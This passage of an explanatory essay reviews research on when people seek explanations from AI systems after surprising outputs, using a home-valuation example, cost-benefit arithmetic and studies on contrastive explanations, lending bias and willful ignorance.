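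On this account, a random order of songs isn't surprising, because the explanation comes to mind at once. A price of 420,000 would surprise an owner who can't think of a reason for it more than one who remembers the main road, even if both had thought the price equally unlikely. So the owner who clicks has tried to explain the price and got stuck. Worryingly, a person's own guess can remove the surprise whether or not it is true. An owner who thinks "it must be the main road" may never discover that the tool has the wrong floor area.

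If surprise comes from trying to explain something, it can't also start the attempt, and Liquin and Lombrozo note that this complicates the idea of surprise as a trigger. Foster and Keane describe a model by the psychologist Pezzo that offers one solution. In this model, an unexpected outcome makes people try to make sense of it, and their surprise stays high only if they fail. The outcome's improbability would then matter at first, and the difficulty of explaining it afterwards.

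Babies also appear to look for explanations, even though they can't ask for them. Perez and Feigenson (2022), in *Violations of expectation trigger infants to search for explanations*, showed 46 babies of about 11 months a toy rolling down a ramp and behind a screen, towards a wall whose top was visible above the screen. When the experimenter removed the screen, the toy was either in front of the wall or on the far side, as if it had passed through. The babies then had 30 seconds with that toy and a new one. Those who had seen the impossible outcome explored the toy from the event more than those who had seen the ordinary outcome.

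In a second experiment, babies saw the same impossible event, but the experimenter then showed them that the wall had a large hole in it. These babies took no special interest in the toy. A third experiment had the same result, and the longer a baby had looked at the hole, the more it ignored the toy. If surprise simply made babies more active, the hole should have made no difference.

How the babies handle a toy also depends on what surprised them. Stahl and Feigenson had earlier found that babies tended to bang a toy that seemed to have passed through a wall and to drop one that seemed to have floated. Perez and Feigenson acknowledge that these babies may only have been trying to make the event happen again, but the experiments with the hole are harder to explain that way. The babies had no decision to make about the toy and no advice to accept or reject, so their search was close to pure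 curiosity, and it stopped once they had an explanation.

### How often does a disagreement mean that the AI is wrong?

Someone checking for errors, by contrast, asks how likely the output is to be wrong. Suppose the tool and the owner each judge whether a house is worth more than 450,000. The tool is right 90 per cent of the time and the owner 80 per cent. Assume also that their errors are independent, so the owner is no more likely to be wrong about houses the tool gets wrong than about other houses.

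Out of 100 houses, the tool and the owner are both right on 72 (0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72). Only the tool is right on 18, only the owner is right on 8, and both are wrong on 2. A yes/no question has only one wrong answer, so they also agree on those 2.

The tool and the owner therefore disagree about 26 houses, and the tool is wrong about 8 of them (31 per cent). They agree about 74 houses, and the tool is wrong about 2 of those (under 3 per cent). An error is more than 11 times as likely when they disagree, so an owner who can check only some outputs should check the ones that seem wrong.

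But the owner is wrong in 18 of the 26 disagreements, so someone who rejects every output they disagree with will reject more good advice than bad. And 2 of the tool's 10 errors cause no disagreement, so a user who checks only surprising outputs will never check them.

Surprise becomes a weaker sign of error as the AI improves. If the tool were right 99 per cent of the time and owners were still right 80 per cent of the time, they would disagree on about 21 houses in 100, and the tool would be wrong in only 4 per cent of those cases. If their errors are independent of the tool's, owners would still agree with a fifth of the tool's errors, because they are wrong a fifth of the time.

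Expected information gain also applies to the question of whether the tool is wrong. In the original example, the owner's uncertainty about this is 0.89 bits after a disagreement and 0.18 bits after an agreement, so an explanation that settled the question would be about five times as informative after a disagreement. Uncertainty is greatest when the tool is equally likely to be right or wrong, and it falls again as the owner becomes sure that the tool is wrong. This would explain why Dhaliwal's participants asked little at both extremes, though it isn't the only possible reason.

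It is optimistic to assume that owners and valuation tools make independent errors, because both rely on recent sales nearby and a district with few sales can mislead both. In the table, the tool stays 90 per cent accurate and the owner 80 per cent, and only the number of houses both get wrong changes.

| Houses in 100 that both get wrong | Disagreements | Tool wrong when they disagree | Tool wrong when they agree | Tool's errors that cause no disagreement |
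|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 | 33% | 0% | none |
| 2 (independent errors) | 26 | 31% | 3% | a fifth |
| 5 | 20 | 25% | 6% | half |
| 10 | 10 | 0% | 11% | all |

In the third row, half of the tool's errors cause no disagreement, even though the correlation between the two sets of errors is only 0.25. In the last row, the owner is wrong about every house that the tool gets wrong. Every disagreement is then the owner's mistake, and the tool is wrong only when the owner agrees with it, so agreement is more worrying than disagreement.

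Users can also create this correlation themselves. An owner who has no price in mind before seeing 420,000 may find it reasonable, but that agreement isn't evidence that the price is right. A person may also know too little to notice anything odd. Foster and Keane repeat an example from Adler, who writes about education, in which two friends are watching American football and a team punts on third down. The friend who knows little about the game isn't surprised until the other explains what has happened.

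Errors are a little easier to notice when a question has more than two possible answers, as with prices and diagnoses. If the tool values a house at 420,000, the owner values it at 500,000 and it is worth 460,000, both are wrong but they still disagree. The owner would therefore be surprised by some errors that would go unnoticed with a yes/no question.

The value of checking also depends on how much harm a mistake would do. Suppose the owner would otherwise follow the tool, and following a wrong answer would cost 10,000. In the original example, a check that always revealed the truth would be worth about 3,100 on average after a disagreement and about 270 after an agreement. Reading an explanation is a less reliable check, and how much it helps is a separate question. When Facebook shows someone a strange post, a mistake does almost no harm, so error checking can't explain much of why people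 want an explanation. Curiosity and worry about personal data fit Haque and colleagues' interviews better.

### What ends the search

Researchers could also ask people directly why they want an explanation. *Metrics for Explainable AI* (Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues, 2018) includes a short checklist for this, and *Measures for explainable AI* (2023) contains the same six items. Participants who have just asked for an explanation tick every reason that applies. Five of the reasons are that they want to know what the AI just did, whether they understand the system correctly, what it will do next, why it didn't decide differently, and what it would have done in other circumstances. The sixth is that they were surprised and want to know "what I missed".

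All six reasons on the curiosity checklist concern understanding. None is a suspicion that the AI is wrong, and the item about surprise implies that the user missed something. An owner who suspects that the tool has the wrong floor area would probably tick the item about what the AI just did, and the researcher would then count an error check as curiosity. Elsewhere, Hoffman and colleagues include "What do I do if it gets it wrong?" in their list of questions that lead people to seek explanations, and they connect it with a desire to avoid mistakes. Adding an item such as "I think the AI may be wrong" to the checklist would let researchers separate curiosity from checking for errors.

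The motives also differ in what satisfies them. A curious owner stops when 420,000 makes sense, as the babies stopped when they had seen the hole in the wall. The owner may be satisfied to learn that the tool took off 60,000 for the main road, without knowing whether 60,000 is too much. A plausible reason that the tool didn't use, such as the old boiler, would satisfy this owner just as well.

An owner who is checking for errors stops once they have decided whether the price is right. They might be able to decide without an explanation, by getting an estimate from a local estate agent or a second valuation tool. Once the house is sold, this owner has little reason to click on "Why this price?", whereas a curious one might still want to know. An owner who spots a wrong floor area in the panel can correct it and leave without learning how the tool uses the figure.

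## When do surprised people not ask?

Dhaliwal's participants used few explanations when they strongly agreed or strongly disagreed with the system, and the most when their agreement was somewhere in between. This suggests that surprise alone isn't enough to make people ask, because requests would then keep rising as disagreement grew.

Those who disagreed strongly may not have asked because they had already decided to reject the advice, or because they had lost faith in the program and expected its reasons to be as bad as its conclusions. A homeowner who is sure that a figure of 420,000 is absurd might close the page for either reason.

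### When does asking pay?

An explanation can save a person money or trouble by exposing a mistake they would otherwise have acted on. If that is all it does, asking pays on average when:

chance of error × chance that reading reveals it × loss avoided > effort

The loss and the effort have to be in the same units. Suppose that acting on a wrong answer loses the owner 100 units, that finding and reading the explanation takes 5 units of time and bother, and that reading it reveals an error, when there is one, half the time. In the earlier calculation, the tool is wrong in 8 of its 26 disagreements with the owner and in 2 of their 74 agreements. After a disagreement, asking saves 8/26 × 0.5 × 100 = 15.4 units on average, about three times the effort. After an agreement it saves 2/74 × 0.5 × 100 = 1.4 units, which is less than the effort, so the owner does better not to ask.

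With the same figures, asking is worthwhile after a disagreement only if the loss from a mistake would be more than about 33, and after an agreement only if it would be more than 370.

Much everyday software falls well below both figures. Bunt, Lount and Lauzon (2012), in *Are Explanations Always Important?*, studied "low-cost" systems, where a poor suggestion does little harm. In interviews with 21 people, they found that people tended to feel that viewing an explanation would take more effort than it was worth, and that people could sometimes understand a system without one. Another 14 people kept diaries for two weeks and wanted an explanation in only 7 per cent of their entries. The entries cover daily use in general, so they don't show how often people wanted an explanation after a surprising suggestion. People probably open explanations even less often than they want them.

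Asking also becomes less worthwhile as tools improve. If the tool were right 99 per cent of the time, it would be wrong in about 4 per cent of its disagreements with the owner, and asking about a disagreement would save about 1.9. The owner would then do better not to ask, even about a surprising price, unless a mistake would cost more than about 260. So a decline in requests doesn't necessarily mean people are being lazy, though it will leave some of the remaining errors unchecked.

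As it stands, though, the rule doesn't produce Dhaliwal's curve. It makes asking more valuable the more likely an error is, so people who are sure the system is wrong should ask the most. The problem is the term "loss avoided", because an owner who is sure that 420,000 is wrong will reject it and avoid the loss without reading an explanation. An explanation can help this owner only by showing that the price was right.

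The table allows for this. It assumes that rejecting a correct price costs 100, the same as following a wrong one, and that reading the explanation settles the question half the time.

| Chance that the tool is wrong | What the owner would do without asking | Average saving from asking | Worth an effort of 5? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.7% (after agreement) | Follow the price | 1.4 | No |
| 10% | Follow the price | 5.0 | Break-even |
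| 30.8% (after disagreement) | Follow the price | 15.4 | Yes |
| 50% | Either | 25.0 | Yes |
| 80% | Reject the price | 10.0 | Yes |
| 97% | Reject the price | 1.5 | No |

As the chance of error grows, the saving rises and then falls, like Dhaliwal's curve, and asking is worthwhile only when that chance is between 10 and 90 per cent. The range narrows if the owner can get advice elsewhere. If a good estate agent works next door, for example, and rejecting a right price therefore costs only 25, asking is worthwhile only between 10 and 60 per cent. Some of Jin and colleagues' interviewees seem to have been in this position, since they preferred a second opinion from a person to the AI's reasons.

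Dhaliwal's curve only weakly supports the rule, because almost any account in which people ask when they are in doubt would produce the same shape. A better test is whether people ask more when a mistake would have worse consequences for them, and less when they expect little from the answer.

### Half of the hosts didn't ask

To measure how often surprised people ask for an explanation, you need a group in which everyone gets an unexpected output and anyone can ask about it. Tracy Jenkin, Anton Ovchinnikov and two colleagues set up such a group. *Explaining Away AI Insights*, from Smith School of Business, where most of them work, describes the experiment.

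The participants were 363 university business students, who played hosts on a fictitious short-term rental site. They learned that similar units had rented for $110 to $170, and each chose a price. An adviser, either a person or an AI, then recommended raising or lowering it. The students could ask the adviser for an explanation before setting a final price.

Every recommendation would have increased the student's expected revenue, which is the price multiplied by the chance of renting at that price. A lower price can do this if it makes a booking likely enough. If a flat has an 80 per cent chance of renting at $150 and a 95 per cent chance at $130, the lower price raises expected revenue from $120 to $123.50. But the host sees a loss of $20 against a better chance of a booking, and people tend to feel a loss more strongly than an equal gain. Students advised to lower the price were significantly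 less likely to accept the advice than those advised to raise it. This difference was smaller when the adviser was an AI.

Only about half of the students asked for an explanation, and they asked the AI less often than they asked a person. The share would probably be lower in ordinary use, where asking takes more effort, although a real host would have more to lose and so might ask more often. The experiment had no group whose adviser agreed with them, so we can't tell how many students asked because they were surprised.

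The researchers suggest that people see an AI as more competent with data but less likely to give an explanation they can understand. Either belief would lower the value of asking, because a competent AI is less likely to have made an error and a confusing explanation is less likely to reveal one. With the figures used above, cutting the chance that reading reveals an error from 50 to 15 per cent reduces the saving after a disagreement from 15.4 to 4.6, slightly less than the effort. People who work with these systems had told the researchers beforehand that AI explanations may be poor, so students who expected poor explanations may have been right.

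Many of the students who asked still kept their original price, and the published paper, *Explanation Seeking and Anomalous Recommendation Adherence*, reports that seeking an explanation had only a limited effect on whether people followed the advice. The half who didn't ask may have missed very little, but this is uncertain because the students chose whether to ask, and those who did may have been the ones most attached to their own price. The advice was also always good, so the experiment can't show whether asking would have protected anyone from bad advice.

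### Refusing or accepting without looking further

Someone who doesn't ask still has to decide what to do with the advice. *Sensemaking and AI* (Di Prisco and Dello Russo, 2026) reports three experiments on how people deal with an unexpected AI suggestion. It distinguishes people who try to work out the reasoning behind the suggestion from people who accept or refuse it blindly. The AI gave no reasons, so participants had no explanation to request. The experiments therefore show how hard people look for reasons on their own.

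In the first study, people recruited online had to fill the gaps in four number puzzles and explain their answers. The first two puzzles were easy and taught them to expect numbers that kept rising. The third worked the same way, but half the participants saw a message that their answer was wrong, whatever they had written. The fourth puzzle ran 4, 12, gap, 28, gap. Adding eight each time gives 20 and 36. The AI, which participants believed had been right 70 per cent of the time in tests, suggested 40 and 36, which would make the sequence jump to 40 and then drop to 28.

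Participants had to click a button to see the AI's suggestion. Of the 132 who had the button, 39 (30 per cent) never clicked it, so the suggestion could not surprise them. Di Prisco and Dello Russo left them out of the analysis. The 39 did not differ significantly from the rest in age, personality, trust in technology or any other characteristic measured.

The odd suggestion slowed people down. Those who saw it spent an average of 110 seconds on the fourth puzzle, compared with 69 for those who had no suggestion. An unexpected failure on the third puzzle had about the same effect, with averages of 108 seconds for people who had one and 66 for those who didn't. People who had both the suggestion and the failure averaged 124 seconds, and people who had neither averaged 46.

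The failure also changed how people responded to the suggestion. The counts in this table are derived from the totals and odds ratios in the paper.

| Response to the AI's suggestion | After success on the third puzzle (41 people) | After failure on the third puzzle (52 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Refused it blindly | 22 (54%) | 9 (17%) |
| Tried to explain it, then refused it | 12 (29%) | 23 (44%) |
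| Accepted it without being able to explain it | 6 (15%) | 18 (35%) |
| Explained it and accepted it | 1 (2%) | 2 (4%) |

People who had no reason to doubt themselves mostly dismissed the suggestion without considering it. After a failure, far fewer people dismissed it and more tried to make sense of it, but the share who accepted it without an explanation also more than doubled.

The cost and benefit rule can explain all of this if the failure lowered people's confidence in their own answers. If the puzzle is a yes/no question, the AI's 70 per cent is taken at face value, and its errors are independent of the person's, then a person who is 98 per cent sure of their own answer should think there is a 95 per cent chance that the AI is wrong when they disagree. By the earlier table, that is too high for checking to be worthwhile. A person who is only 50 per cent sure should put the chance at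 30 per cent and look into it. Someone whose confidence has dropped to 10 per cent should put it at about 5 per cent and take the AI's answer.

But the third row of the table includes everyone who accepted the suggestion and couldn't explain it, even those who had tried hard. In the second study, 50 master's students thought aloud as they worked on the same puzzles, and this time the suggestion appeared automatically. Twelve students refused it with little or no attempt to explain it, and 11 of them had just succeeded on the third puzzle. One called the 40 "an unusable answer". Six accepted it without finding a reason, though five of them had looked for one. Many of the first study's "blind" accepters had therefore probably looked for a reason and given up.

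Students who had failed the third puzzle spent an average of 106 seconds trying to explain the AI's suggestion, compared with 41 seconds for the others. The extra effort didn't always help them judge it. Of the 11 students who accepted the suggestion, 7 spent all their remaining time trying to justify it and never looked for an answer of their own. One "became obsessed with finding the pattern by looking at the solution". Some accepted the suggestion without finding a reason for it, even though this reduced their chance of winning a prize. Di Prisco and Dello Russo use the term "problematization pivoting" for this shift from asking what the answer is to asking why the AI's answer is right.

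The cost and benefit rule doesn't explain this behaviour, because these students weren't looking for an error. An owner surprised by the price of 420,000 could do the same, by spending an evening thinking of reasons why the house might be worth so little instead of phoning an estate agent to check.

The third study tested how this affects people's answers. All 163 participants received the false message about the third puzzle, then saw one of three suggestions for the fourth, or none. The coherent suggestion continued the rising pattern (4, 12, 16, 28, 44, where each number after the second is the sum of the two before it). The odd suggestion, reused from the first study, broke the rising pattern but fitted another. The wrong suggestion put 48 in the first gap and fitted no pattern. An answer counted as correct if it fitted any possible pattern.

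| Suggestion | Correct answers | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 89.7% | 75 seconds |
| Coherent | 90% | 88 seconds |
| Odd but possible | 100% | 107 seconds |
| Wrong | 65% | 118 seconds |

The wrong suggestion raised the share of incorrect answers from about 10 to 35 per cent. The people who saw it also took the longest, so spending more time didn't prevent these errors. The perfect score for the odd suggestion is less impressive than it looks, because anyone who copied the AI's answer was correct.

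The odds of people accepting a suggestion without an explanation were also three times as high for the wrong suggestion as for the coherent one. This difference fell just short of statistical significance, but it became significant when the analysis accounted for individual differences such as trust in AI. The wrong suggestion made no sense to anyone who looked into it, so participants could only reject it or take it on trust.

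People solving number puzzles have almost nothing to go on except the pattern, whereas the owner knows the house and the street. Di Prisco and Dello Russo think people in ordinary work might resist AI suggestions less than their participants did, because they could more easily come up with their own explanation for an odd suggestion. If so, a surprising output could seem reasonable before they thought to ask about it.

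### Preferring not to know

In a lending experiment, many people declined an explanation that they could get with little effort. In *Preference for Explainable AI* (Chan, 2026), participants acted as loan officers and decided on real $10,000 loans from a private American lender, with the help of an AI's predictions of who would default. According to Rand (2026), in *Employees Aren’t Questioning AI Advice Enough*, the 2,512 participants reviewed pairs of unemployed borrowers who needed money for living expenses. In each pair, the AI put one borrower's chance of default below 10 per cent and the other's above 90 per cent. Participants could follow the AI and fund only the low-risk borrower, or override it and approve both loans. Before deciding, many could choose whether to see an explanation, which might reveal that race or gender had affected the prediction.

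*Preference for explainable AI*, a summary of the study of the same name, reports that some participants received a fixed bonus of $0.50, while others received $1.00 only if the loan was repaid. By the cost and benefit rule, people whose bonus depended on repayment should want more information of every kind. They did want the AI's prediction more often, but they were 8.8 percentage points more likely than those with the fixed bonus to avoid the explanation.

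The difference between the two pay schemes depended on what the explanation was about. Chan tested this by replacing the borrowers' race and gender with an arbitrary detail. The plan for the experiment, *Preference for Explainable AI Experiment* (Chan, 2025), specified that this would be whether the borrower's phone number was odd or even. The difference almost vanished in this version, according to Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Explanations on Mute*. It also faded when Chan presented the explanations as purely financial. Someone could defend the rule by pointing out that the AI's advice was already the most profitable, so an explanation couldn't increase anyone's bonus. That might explain indifference to the explanation, but not why its subject mattered.

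Participants had something to lose by finding out that the AI was biased. When an explanation showed that race and gender had raised a borrower's predicted risk, participants were 7.4 percentage points more likely to move towards treating the two borrowers equally, a rise from about 18 to 26 per cent. A loan officer whose bonus depends on repayment accepts more risk by treating them equally. An officer who doesn't know about the bias can follow the AI, protect the bonus and not feel responsible. Chan calls this "willful ignorance".

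Other people didn't accept ignorance as an excuse. When participants could reduce the pay of officers who had followed a biased recommendation, the penalties came to 13.3 per cent of earnings. The penalties were 51 per cent higher for officers who had chosen not to find out whether race and gender played a part.

The rule needs another cost to cover this case:

chance of error × chance that reading reveals it × loss avoided > effort + chance of unwelcome news × cost of knowing it

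Suppose the owner from the earlier example thinks there is a 50% chance that the explanation contains news that would cost them 30 in money or peace of mind. Asking now costs 5 + 15 = 20, more than the 15.4 it saves, so the owner doesn't ask. An extra term like this can explain almost any refusal after the fact, so it is useful only if a researcher can vary it separately. Chan's version with the phone numbers does this by removing most of the unwelcome news while leaving the rest of the task much the same.

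House sellers could have a similar motive. An owner who expected 500,000 and gets 580,000 might prefer not to discover that the tool has counted a bedroom that doesn't exist. If so, pleasant surprises should lead to fewer requests for explanation than unpleasant ones of the same size. Exceptions include Jin and colleagues' interviewee who wanted to look into a pleasingly low risk of diabetes.

But this kind of avoidance probably explains only a small part of why people don't ask. About 80 per cent of Chan's participants chose to see the risk scores, and only about 45 per cent chose to see an explanation. Most of those who skipped the explanation would presumably have done so under either pay scheme, since the bonus accounts for a gap of only about 9 points. The experiment also didn't measure whether the AI's ratings surprised anyone. It shows that people can have a reason not to ask, and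 surprise wouldn't necessarily remove that reason.

### Underestimating what an explanation could reveal

People can also fail to ask because they misjudge how useful the answer would be. In Chan's second experiment, which removed the conflict between profit and fairness, participants predicted whether a borrower had repaid a loan. The AI had labelled the loan high risk, and the borrower had a two-year gap in employment. Participants said how much they would pay for an explanation that revealed whether the gap had led to the label.

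Participants then learned, for free, that the borrower had spent those two years studying full-time for a professional certificate, when most people would have assumed a lost job. This should have made the explanation more valuable, because participants needed it to tell whether the AI had based its label on the gap. If it had, the label was suspect, but otherwise the warning still stood. Yet the amount participants were willing to pay for the explanation fell by 25.6 per cent. It rose by 23.7 per cent only when Chan took them through this reasoning.

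The homeowner could make the same mistake. Suppose the owner replaced the boiler last month. Before that, a panel listing "old boiler" among the reasons for the price would have been little help in judging whether the price was wrong. Now it would show that the tool is using out-of-date information. In the rule, the chance that reading the panel reveals an error might rise from 5 to 80 per cent, and the saving after a disagreement from 1.5 to 24.6. An owner who thinks "I already know about the boiler" may skip the panel even though it is now worth reading.

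Experience with explanations may not correct this kind of misjudgement. Dhaliwal found that participants who used more feedback explanations, which give reasons after the advice, made more accurate judgements but did not give higher ratings of usefulness. Those who used more feedforward explanations, which give general guidance beforehand, rated usefulness higher but were no more accurate. If participants chose how many explanations to open, the more careful ones may have both read more and judged better, so the explanations may not account for all of the gain in accuracy. Still, users who decide whether to ask again by how useful the last explanation seemed could easily learn to skip the explanations that help them.

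## What do people want to be told when an output is unexpected?

An owner who asks "why 420,000?" can get a true answer that doesn't help. Suppose the tool replies that the house is on a main road. The similar house that sold for 500,000 in the spring is a few doors down on the same road, so the road can't explain the 80,000 difference.

### Why this and not that?

According to Tim Miller's *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), a review of philosophy and psychology for AI researchers, people who ask why something happened usually want to know why it happened instead of something else. The philosopher Peter Lipton calls the event that happened the fact and the alternative the foil. For the owner, the fact is a price of 420,000 and the foil is 500,000. A contrastive explanation explains the difference between them.

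People often leave the foil unsaid and expect the listener to work it out. Miller's example is the question "Why did Elizabeth open the door?" The person asking may wonder why she didn't leave it closed, or why Michael didn't open it. "Because she was hot" explains why she didn't leave the door closed, but not why she opened it instead of turning on the air conditioning, since being hot is a reason to do either. The main road fails as an answer in the same way, because it lowers the price of both houses.

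A list of factors measured from the average price often has this weakness. In the table, the average is 450,000, and each figure is how much a feature adds to or subtracts from it.

| Feature | Owner's house | House down the road | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main road | −45,000 | −45,000 | 0 |
| Garden | +20,000 | +25,000 | −5,000 |
| Boiler | −15,000 | +5,000 | −20,000 |
| Floor area | +10,000 | +65,000 | −55,000 |
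| Estimate | 420,000 | 500,000 | −80,000 |

A panel about the owner's house would list the main road first and the floor area last, as a small plus. But the main road explains none of the gap between the houses, and the floor area explains most of it. An owner who reads that the tool recorded the house as 20 square metres smaller than its neighbour may well check the measurement, which nothing in the list would prompt them to do.

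Contrastive explanations can also be shorter than complete ones. Miller gives the example of a program that labels a picture of a small creature as a beetle. Its six legs are enough to explain why the label is "beetle" rather than "spider", but a complete explanation would also have to cover features such as wings and eyes, because six legs alone don't make an animal a beetle.

Miller reports that the philosophers Van Bouwel and Weber think some "why" questions have no hidden foil and simply ask how a fact came about. In their view, people ask these mostly out of curiosity, and ask contrastive questions when something unexpected happens. The two philosophers also distinguish contrasts that are easy to confuse. The owner could be asking why the house is worth 420,000 rather than 500,000, why it is worth less than the neighbour's, or why it is worth less than it was a year ago. Answering the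 last question requires last year's estimate and the changes in the market since then, which is different information from a comparison with the neighbour's house.

A contrastive question can also rest on a false assumption. If the tool would value the neighbour's house at only 430,000, differences between the two houses can't explain the 80,000 the owner asked about. A useful reply would tell the owner that the spring buyer paid far more than the tool would have estimated.

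Researchers often discuss contrastive explanations alongside counterfactual ones, which describe a change to the input that would change the output. "With another 29 square metres, the estimate would be about 500,000" is a counterfactual explanation. It doesn't mention the neighbour's house, and it describes a house the owner doesn't have. Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2024), in *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills*, point out that the distinction blurs when there are only two possible outputs. For example, whatever would turn a loan refusal into an approval also explains why the loan was refused.

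### The questions that designers hear

"Why not?" is one of several questions that a surprised owner might ask. Liao, Gruen and Miller (2020), in *Questioning the AI*, drew up a list of nine kinds of question that users might put to an AI system. They started from what existing explanation techniques could answer, then used the list in interviews with 20 designers and other practitioners who worked on AI products at IBM. The owner's versions might be these:

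| Kind of question | What the owner might ask |
|---|---|
| Why | Why is the estimate 420,000? |
| Why not | Why isn't it 500,000? |
| How to be that | What would have to change for it to reach 500,000? |
| How to still be this | What could I change without moving the estimate? |
| What if | What would it be with a new boiler? |
| How | How does the tool value houses in general? |
| Input | Which past sales did it learn from? |
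| Output | Is this an asking price or a selling price? |
| Performance | How often is it wrong by more than a tenth? |

The designers described explanations as critical when an output was disagreeable, unexpected or unfamiliar, because people then needed to assess the AI's judgement before deciding what to do. They also stressed what users would do next. One designer worked on a tool that predicts late deliveries. Users can't do anything about a delay caused by bad weather, but they may be able to fix a small problem with a quick phone call. Similarly, the owner can do something about a wrong floor area or an old boiler, but not about the road.

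This evidence is second-hand, since the designers were speaking for their users. It also can't show how often people mean "why not?" when they say "why?", because Liao and colleagues put both questions on one card to save time. Of the 170 user questions from the interviews, 124 fitted the nine categories, and Liao and colleagues set aside 22 of the rest as too specific to one product. *Identifying Explanation Needs of End-users* (2023) found only a few papers that had used the list to study users' needs directly.

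### Riveiro and Thill's text classifier

If surprised people want to know why an AI did not give the output they expected, they should be most satisfied with an explanation that mentions that output. Riveiro and Thill (2021) tested this in *'That's (not) the output I expected!'* by showing 181 participants the outputs of a text classifier, a program that sorts texts into categories, together with explanations. Factual explanations gave the reasons for the category the program chose. Counterfactual explanations, as Riveiro and Thill use the term, gave the reasons for that category instead of another, which makes them contrastive in Miller's sense.

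Riveiro and Thill expected factual explanations to suit outputs that matched people's expectations, and counterfactual ones to suit outputs that didn't. Among other things, they measured how well participants understood the system, how satisfied they were with the explanation and how much they felt they needed to interact further (Riveiro, 2024, *Explanations, expectations and empirical studies*, slides).

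Factual explanations suited outputs that matched people's expectations. When outputs didn't match, neither factual nor counterfactual explanations seemed appropriate, although there were signs that the counterfactual ones contained some of what people needed. Riveiro and Thill found this somewhat surprising given the research on how people explain things to each other.

One possible reason is that "unexpected" and "wrong" were hard to tell apart in this task. In the slides, Riveiro words the hypothesis about mismatched outputs as one about incorrect predictions. If a program files an obvious football report under politics, a reader can see the mistake. Explaining why it chose politics rather than sport then means justifying a choice that had no good reason behind it, whereas Elizabeth presumably had a sensible motive for opening the door. A reader who has noticed the mistake may care more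 about how the program came to make it.

A follow-up study, Riveiro and Thill's *The challenges of providing explanations of AI systems* (2022), gives weak support for the same conclusion. It described situations involving a text classifier and asked people which explanation they would prefer. One group chose from a list, and another group, of 55 people, answered in their own words. When the output matched expectations, most people wanted no explanation, and the rest wanted a factual one. This agrees with Jin and colleagues' interviews.

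When the output didn't match their expectations, people who chose from a list of explanation types disagreed about what they wanted. Those who answered in their own words slightly favoured a mechanistic explanation, which describes how the system's internal workings led to the output. Riveiro's slides list the options as factual, counterfactual, a mixture of the two, other information, and no explanation. Anyone who wanted a mechanistic explanation would have had to choose "other information", so the list may have hidden a fairly common preference. *The challenges of providing explanations of AI systems* suggests that such differences in how researchers ask may explain some of the disagreement between studies. Riveiro concludes that no single type of explanation suits unexpected outputs.

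People can also prefer one kind of explanation even when it helps them no more than another. When 127 volunteers tried to predict a simple AI system's decisions, counterfactual explanations made them more accurate than no explanation did, but no more accurate than causal explanations did. The volunteers still found the counterfactual explanations more satisfying and trusted them more.

Buçinca and colleagues had more success with contrastive explanations. Their 628 participants chose suitable exercises for people, in most cases with an AI's recommendation. Some read one-sided explanations, which gave only the reasons for the AI's choice. Others read contrastive explanations, which gave the reasons that choice was better than the one an average person would probably make. The contrastive explanations improved participants' own skill at the task significantly more, and decisions made with the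 AI's help were equally accurate with both kinds.

The two results are compatible if the best explanation depends on who is mistaken. Buçinca and colleagues designed their explanations to fill a gap in the user's knowledge, so people learned something true from the contrast. In a text classification task, the mismatch was probably often the program's mistake, and people could then learn nothing about the text from a contrast. An owner who sees 420,000 doesn't know whether the mistake is theirs or the tool's. If the tool has the right floor area, the owner needs to hear that the house is smaller than the neighbour's. If the area is wrong, the owner needs to find out where the tool got its measurement.

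### Reasons after a surprise and after a failure

In *Automated Rationale Generation* (2019), Ehsan, Tambwekar and colleagues asked about surprises and failures separately. They worked with a program that plays *Frogger*, an arcade game in which a frog crosses a busy road and then a river on floating logs. Sixty people played the game and explained their moves aloud. The researchers used more than 2,000 of these explanations to train a neural network to put the program's moves into words.

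One version of the network used only the squares around the frog and gave short reasons, such as that the path ahead was clear. The other used the whole board and gave longer reasons that looked further ahead. A group of 65 people compared the two styles and imagined a companion robot that explained itself in one or the other. If the robot had made a mistake, 46 preferred the detailed style and 17 the short one. If it had done something unexpected that wasn't wrong, 45 preferred the detailed style and 18 the short one.

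People's preferences were almost the same after a mistake as after a harmless surprise, but their reasons differed. After a mistake they wanted to find the faulty step and fix it, while after a harmless surprise they wanted to understand how the robot had interpreted the situation. These reasons are close to error checking and curiosity, and here the same explanation served both. Some people who chose the short style thought it would be easier to find a mistake one step at a time.

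When Ehsan and colleagues asked which style gave people more confidence in the program, people also preferred the detailed one, by 48 to 15. So people may like detail whether or not anything unexpected has happened. The reasons were also made to sound like a human player's, so they could be plausible without reflecting how the program actually decided, which matters to anyone looking for a faulty step.

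### What experts ask for

A person needs some idea of the right answer to have a foil, and experts more often have one. In 2006, researchers reported an experiment in which 146 insolvency professionals, 64 of them partners or managers and 82 less senior, worked on a complex judgement with a fully functioning expert system. The system offered general guidance while they entered information, reasons after it gave its recommendation, and definitions.

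Novices used the general guidance more than experts did, while experts used more of the reasons given afterwards. Novices also opened more explanations of facts and terms, and experts opened more explanations of procedure, meaning how to get from the facts to a conclusion. This fits Mao and Benbasat's finding that a larger share of professionals' requests were for the steps behind a conclusion.

An estate agent who would have listed the house at 500,000 can ask why the tool's figure is lower, but a first-time seller with no figure in mind can't. But the experiment didn't record what the professionals expected, so it can't show that their expectations caused the difference.

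Experts who used the reasons given afterwards also followed the system's recommendations more closely, and the effect grew with use. They may have found what they were looking for, or the reasons may have persuaded them.

### Working out an answer from the user's expectation

Some researchers have tried to compute the explanation a surprised person needs. Sember and Zukerman's *Strategies for Generating Micro Explanations for Bayesian Belief Networks* (online edition 2013) describes an early attempt, from about 1989. A Bayesian belief network is a program that updates the probabilities of connected hypotheses as information comes in. Sember and Zukerman's procedure works out what the reader will expect and checks whether the result agrees. If it does, a one-line reason is enough. Otherwise, it looks for the cause of the mismatch and explains that.

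Suppose a program is weighing three diseases. For each one, it multiplies how strongly the known causes point to the disease by how well the disease fits the evidence, then scales the results to add up to 100 per cent. The numbers are Sember and Zukerman's, and the diseases are added for illustration.

| Disease | Fit with the evidence | Support from causes, before and after | Belief, before and after |
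|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.95 | 0.30, then 0.33 | 45%, then 43% |
| B | 0.90 | 0.38, then 0.46 | 54%, then 57% |
| C | 0.01 | 0.32, then 0.21 | 0.5%, then 0.3% |

A doctor who learns that the causes now point more strongly to A will expect belief in A to rise, but it falls. The explanation is that the evidence all but rules out C, so A and B are competing, and support for B rose by over 20 per cent while support for A rose by 10. The procedure assumes that every reader expects belief to move in the same direction as support, and doesn't check what this particular doctor expects.

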